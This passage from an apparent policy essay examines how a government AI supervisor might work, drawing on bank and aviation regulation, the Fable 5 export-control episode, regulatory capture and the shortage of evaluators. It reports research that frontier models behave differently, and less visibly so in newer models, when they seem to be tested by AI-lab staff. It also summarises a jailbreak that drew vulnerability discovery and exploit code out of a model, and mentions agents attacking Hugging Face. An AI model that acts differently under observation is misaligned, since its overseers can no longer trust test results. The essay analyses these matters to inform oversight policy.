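A careless company must therefore be at least 8 percentage points more likely to face a hold than a careful one. Poor measurements bring the two chances closer together. Companies' influence over the supervisor lowers the careless company's chance of a hold (*q*), and holds imposed on careful companies for political reasons raise the careful company's chance (*r*).

### Measuring whether a model is safe

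Bank capital ratios and aviation accident rates can both mislead. The thrifts that lost their supervisors reported slightly better capital ratios while their real capital fell, and the safety record of older 737s did not reveal the software flaw in the 737 MAX. Still, officials and companies broadly agreed on what these figures measured, and they had data from thousands of banks and millions of flights.

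AI testers can count how often a model fails at a task, and because the tests run automatically, they can collect far more trials than an aircraft maker can. About three million trials without a failure would show, with 95 percent confidence, that a fault appears less than once in a million uses. But this assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use.

In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes evidence against that assumption. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported giving frontier models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but when the person seemed to work at an AI lab, the models answered more cautiously and reasoned at greater length. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they recognised the person. Newer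 ones don't, which makes the behaviour harder to spot, according to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it has no sign that they are watching. But Steinhardt doubts that random samples of ordinary use would help anyone anticipate new problems.

People can also accept a test result but disagree about how serious it is. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's model Fable 5 after Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company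 tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it also reports that federal researchers who tested the safeguards agreed they were extremely strong.

Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no agreed way to rate a jailbreak, and is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft would score each jailbreak on four criteria:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
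- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily an attacker can find out about it

Anthropic says the Amazon technique essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it, so it might score low on the first two criteria but high on ease of use. A supervisor would have to decide in advance how much weight to give each score, and it should not leave that choice to the companies it will judge.

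Disputed measurements weaken the case for letting officials hold back a model based on their prediction that it is dangerous. The disputes matter less if officials base the decision on whether the company finished its planned tests and how managers answered objections to the launch. Officials can establish those facts even when nobody knows exactly how safe the model is, which would keep *q* well above *r*. A company could respond by planning fewer tests, so the supervisor would have to review the plan too.

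### Models that change within weeks

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and the government restricted it three days later. By the end of the month, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. The classifier stopped Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. The product that returned on 1 July was therefore safer against that technique, but less useful for coding, than the one the government had restricted.

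Aviation regulators can approve an aircraft's design once and rely on that approval for years. An AI supervisor would do better to review how a company changes its models, specify which changes require new tests, and check a sample of the results.

Rapid change can also help a supervisor, because a company can withdraw or repair a model faster than Boeing can modify hundreds of planes. Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and shut off the affected models that evening. But nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download. A supervisor would have to finish checking such a model before the developer released it.

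### Danger before release

An AI model can cause harm while only its developer is using it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running on experimental models. Checks that begin shortly before a product launch would miss this kind of danger.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework in which developers may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. By then, the company may already have been using the model for its own research. The order against Fable 5 did restrict use within Anthropic, but it barred only foreign employees, so American employees could have kept using the model.

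Bank supervision is a better guide here than aircraft certification, because bank examiners watch everyday lending and trading as well as new products. An AI supervisor could ask for notice before a company starts a large training run or gives a new model access to the company's own systems, and could then read the logs of what the model did. The danger from internal use therefore favours continuous supervision over a one-time licence, but the supervisor would need much deeper access to the company.

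### Rivals abroad

The FAA can keep a foreign aircraft out of American service until it meets US standards. An AI supervisor could not control foreign models as easily. Thomas would prohibit American cloud companies and resellers from offering a foreign model unless it had passed the same tests as domestic ones. He concedes a determined user could still reach a model that had not passed, but expects the rule to work better for businesses, which account for most use.

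Thomas proposes a public registry of open-weight model versions that have passed the tests. A company could deploy only a registered version, and would have to declare, under penalty, that it had not weakened the safeguards. This would not stop a criminal from running a private copy.

Anthropic tested the Amazon technique and found that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 and write the same exploit. Shutting off Fable 5 prevented Anthropic's ordinary customers from using the model but, on this evidence, did little to stop an attacker who wanted to use that technique.

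Foreign competition also makes each delay more expensive, but it doesn't remove the danger from the domestic model. In the release example, the month of testing would still be worthwhile unless losing ground to foreign rivals cost the country more than $4.4 billion, the delay's net benefit. A limit on how fast capabilities grow could last for years and would be much harder to justify if foreign developers ignored it. National supervision is therefore better suited to short, targeted holds than to slowing AI development as a whole.

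Thomas's longer-term solution, taken from Google's policy paper, is for each country to test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals. Each government would have to trust tests run by a rival. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saw an opening for safety talks with China. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that Elon Musk suggested American and Chinese labs could review each other's models, but some observers thought this unlikely because the companies compete so fiercely.

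### The advantage of having few companies

The United States has only about five frontier developers, so a supervisor could afford a dedicated team for each. Five teams of 21 people would cost about $105 million a year. The Commerce Department bureau that restricted Fable 5 has asked to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million (S&P Global, 2026), and the increase would cover all five teams.

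Officials could also ask every developer the same question in the same week and compare the answers. That would help them spot a company with an unusually low estimate of a risk, even if they could not calculate the risk themselves.

With only five companies, a hold on one gives the other four a large commercial advantage. This may make officials hesitate to impose a justified hold, and the company's managers may suspect favouritism even if there was none. Specialists also have few potential employers, so an official who offends one or two companies may have far fewer jobs to choose from later.

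### How companies could capture the supervisor

Supervisors are particularly at risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator drifts towards serving the companies it oversees, because they have wide discretion and keep most of their findings confidential. When a supervisor publishes nothing about a company, outsiders can't tell whether the company's models are safe or the supervisor is lenient.

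The pay gap between government and industry is one cause of regulatory capture. An official earning $200,000 could make five times as much at a company she oversees, based on the $1 million market rate that Thomas gives, so she might avoid making enemies there.

The evidence from banking is less worrying. Agarwal and colleagues linked leniency to agencies' lack of money and expertise, not to examiners' prospects of a bank job. An official who wants a company's respect may also try to earn it by finding faults that others missed. The pay gap could therefore harm supervision mainly by leaving the supervisor short of experts. But the gap is probably much wider in AI than it was for those bank examiners, so their behaviour is only a rough guide.

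A supervisor without enough experts has to rely on the companies it supervises. When the government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5, Anthropic promised to assign technical staff to work with government testers and to provide computing power for their research. It also offered to contribute tests that officials could use across the industry. This help could greatly improve the government's work, but it could also lead officials to look mainly for the dangers that one company already knew how to test for.

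Companies can also control what outsiders publish. When Dario Amodei proposed placing evaluators inside Anthropic, he said the company would keep the right to remove sensitive or proprietary information from their reports, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that such redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". A public supervisor could not publish everything, but it could avoid part of this problem if the law gave it full access to the company's information.

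Officials can also be captured without hoping for a job at the company they supervise. If they spend years in its offices, they may make friends there and start to share its view of which risks are worth taking. Chiodo described auditors who get a badge and a desk and enjoy Friday drinks with the staff, and Edwards called embedded evaluation "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But an AI supervisor can't solve the problem by keeping its officials away from staff, because auditors mainly need access to people. According to Chiodo, a million documents are as useless to them as none.

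### Remedies for capture

In his longer article on AI supervision, Wills collects remedies that banking and nuclear regulators use, including moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years. The thrift experiment gives some indirect support for this, because officials sent from other districts stopped the increase in risk without knowing the individual thrifts. Five years is a long time in AI, so the supervisor could rotate its staff more often. It could also keep a few people in place so that each team did not have to relearn how the company works.

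Another remedy is a cooling-off period, which temporarily bars former staff of the supervisory agency from working for companies they oversaw. This reduces the temptation to please a future employer. But a two-year ban could cost an engineer up to $2 million in lost pay, so it might make recruitment even harder. The agency could pay her during the ban or limit it to the companies she oversaw, rather than the whole industry. The bank study found no sign that job prospects made supervisors lenient, so a long industry-wide ban seems hard to justify.

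A compulsory industry levy, such as the one Thomas proposes, can pay for better staff without letting any one company threaten the budget. The finding that poorer agencies were more lenient supports steady funding, but not any particular source of it.

Wills also recommends letting different agencies supervise the same company, comparing one issue across several companies, and appointing someone to argue against the team's conclusions. The record of alternating state and federal bank examiners suggests that a second agency can expose the first one's leniency, but can also undo a strict agency's work. Comparing companies takes fewer resources than adding a second agency, and is easy to arrange with five developers.

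Outsiders can review the supervisor. Outside reviews of the FAA and Boeing found weaknesses, but they began only after the 737 MAX crashes. An AI supervisor would benefit more from regular reviews by outsiders who can see confidential files than from an inquiry after a disaster. There is little evidence that any of these remedies prevents capture, partly because capture is hard to measure.

### The shortage of trusted evaluators

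The White House accord requires six companies to engage external auditors by 31 December 2026, but the field has no agreed standard for what an AI audit should cover. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. If so, six thorough audits would require six teams with much the same skills as the developers, and the companies can pay those experts more than auditors can.

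Evaluators also need people to trust them. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the established evaluators are too close to the leading companies. Critics have singled out people at METR, the nonprofit whose staff have employee-like access at Anthropic, for their ties to AI companies and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. METR helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and one of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's foundation.

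METR says that it takes no money from frontier labs and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at frontier labs are well suited to evaluating models. A rule against every personal or professional tie would exclude many of the people who understand the technology, but an evaluator's own assurance of independence is not enough. The supervisor could require staff to declare such ties and could take them off cases where the conflict is close.

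The US government has struggled to keep leaders at its testing centre in the Commerce Department. In April 2026 it chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, as director. Khanna (2026) wrote to the department that Burns was out after four days. The White House had realised that he used to work for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited by MeriTalk. A Commerce official said only that the department had chosen to go in another direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). His replacement, Chris Fall, soon resigned. By November, the centre was tiny, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

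Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that rebuilding the government's expertise has to start now. California has begun to organise the private market instead. Johnson's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that in September the state passed one law setting standards for independent verification organisations and another creating a registry of evaluators. That month, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluation.

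*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators. This would address the problem that companies now test their own models or choose who does. But accreditation cannot quickly create more experts. Until there are enough, a national supervisor would probably have to examine a few important decisions closely instead of repeating every company's tests.

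### The export controls on Fable 5

The opposite danger is that officials use their power to punish or favour a company for political reasons. The law currently does little to prevent this, as the order against Fable 5 shows. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* cites reports that the company had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities that fast, so it disabled both models for everyone, and Fable 5 stayed off for 19 days.

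Anthropic says the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau responsible for export controls, later told Congress that officials had assessed the risk themselves. He acknowledged that the order had not gone through an interagency review and said the law did not require one. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned him, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

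The government had reason to be concerned, because the Amazon researchers had found a real way past the safeguards. A White House official described the order as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". But Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that personality differences and the government's difficulty keeping up with the technology contributed to a hasty and blunt response. The episode shows that an outsider could not have told whether officials were acting in bad faith.

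For the developer in the release example, 19 days without sales would cost $380 million. A 26 percent chance of such an order would be enough to make it finish its tests, if finishing them protected it from the order. Anthropic and its partners, including the US government, tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch, but the order came anyway. If companies conclude that careful testing doesn't protect them, they may spend more effort on staying friendly with officials.

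The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information with the government's AI testing centre if anything they disclose can be used against them. It proposes limits that would reduce this fear while still letting the government act in a real emergency. It recommends public criteria for restricting a model, a notice period and a way to appeal. The centre would review models, and the export-control bureau could act only on the centre's written finding. Congressional committees would receive the finding within 48 hours, and an emergency order would expire after 30 days unless officials produced new evidence.

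### Presidents and independent agencies

Courts can correct political misuse, but they may be slow. Anthropic challenged the government's supply-chain-risk label in March 2026, after a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that officials could not impose "sweeping penalties based principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's views" (Fortune, 2026). A 60-day hold starting in March would have ended months before that ruling.

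A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's restrictions on Anthropic. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that the two courts reviewed separate legal designations. The majority found that the Pentagon had enough grounds to consider continued use of Anthropic's models a security risk. The rulings suggest that a company that wins against one order may still lose business under another.

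Congress used to shield some regulators from political pressure by letting the president dismiss their leaders only for good reason, such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down this protection for the Federal Trade Commission in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court's reasoning probably covers any commission that issues binding rules, decides cases against private parties or sues them for the government. A federal AI supervisor that could order a hold would almost certainly be in that group.

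The ruling also weakens the comparison with banking. On the same day, the court kept the protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the central bank's unusual history. But Jones Day (2026) notes that the justices left open how far the Federal Reserve can exercise executive power while it has this protection. *New Supreme Court ruling creates streamlined path for President Trump* (Gargano, 2026) reports that the *Slaughter* ruling directly affects two other bank regulators. Much of the record on bank supervision comes from the Federal Reserve, which had a degree of independence that Congress could not easily give an AI supervisor.

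The aviation record is more encouraging. The president can dismiss the secretary who oversees the FAA, yet the agency kept its limit on 737 MAX production for 21 months, under presidents of both parties. Formal independence may therefore matter less than a public reason for an order and a clear condition for lifting it. But the FAA acted after a panel had blown off a plane in flight, whereas an AI supervisor would often have to defend a delay before anything had visibly gone wrong.

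Congress still has some ways to limit political control. According to the Congressional Research Service, it could require the Senate to approve appointments, or require a supermajority of commissioners to agree before an agency acts. On a commission with members from both parties, a supermajority rule would stop the president's party from punishing a company on its own, but it would also let a minority block an urgent hold on a dangerous model. The rule would therefore make more sense for extending an emergency order than for issuing one.

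### A government that wants its companies to win

A president can also misuse a supervisor by keeping it quiet. The Commerce Department has its AI testing centre evaluate models, but also expects it to help "ensure US dominance of international AI standards" and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. An official who found a serious fault in an American model would know that publishing the finding could help foreign competitors and regulators.

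In June 2026, Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter to two White House officials about reports that someone had told the centre to stop publishing its test results. The letter does not establish the reason for the reported instruction. There can be good reasons to keep a dangerous vulnerability secret, but if the centre publishes no findings, the public can't tell whether it is withholding them for security or for a company's benefit. Foreign rivals give officials the same reason to hurry that domestic rivals give managers, so a national supervisor might have the same conflict between speed and safety that it was supposed to correct in companies.

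### Would an independent board help?

Thomas concedes that any federal agency will follow the politics of the party in power. He proposes giving most of the work to an industry-funded body with a nonprofit board. Only the board could remove its members, so the president could not dismiss them. Their terms would overlap and last longer than four years, so no president could expect to replace them all in one term.

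The government would still need some control over the board. Courts do not let a private body make binding rules without government approval, and some have suggested that the agency must also be able to edit the rules. Thomas would limit those edits to listed subjects and require the agency to give reasons that a court could review. Supporters can fairly say that these conditions would make political interference slower and easier to see than if it came by private letter.

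But the agency would approve the body's budget and keep its veto over new board members and its power over major violations. The board could continue routine testing under a hostile president, but it could not make the agency act on the worst violations. Insulating the board from the president could also easily bring it closer to the companies.

An independent board also could not stop a president from using other powers. The government restricted Fable 5 through export controls when no AI supervisor existed. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would bar the use of such other powers when the stated reason was an imminent catastrophic risk, but officials could try to avoid that limit by giving a different reason, such as access by foreign nationals.
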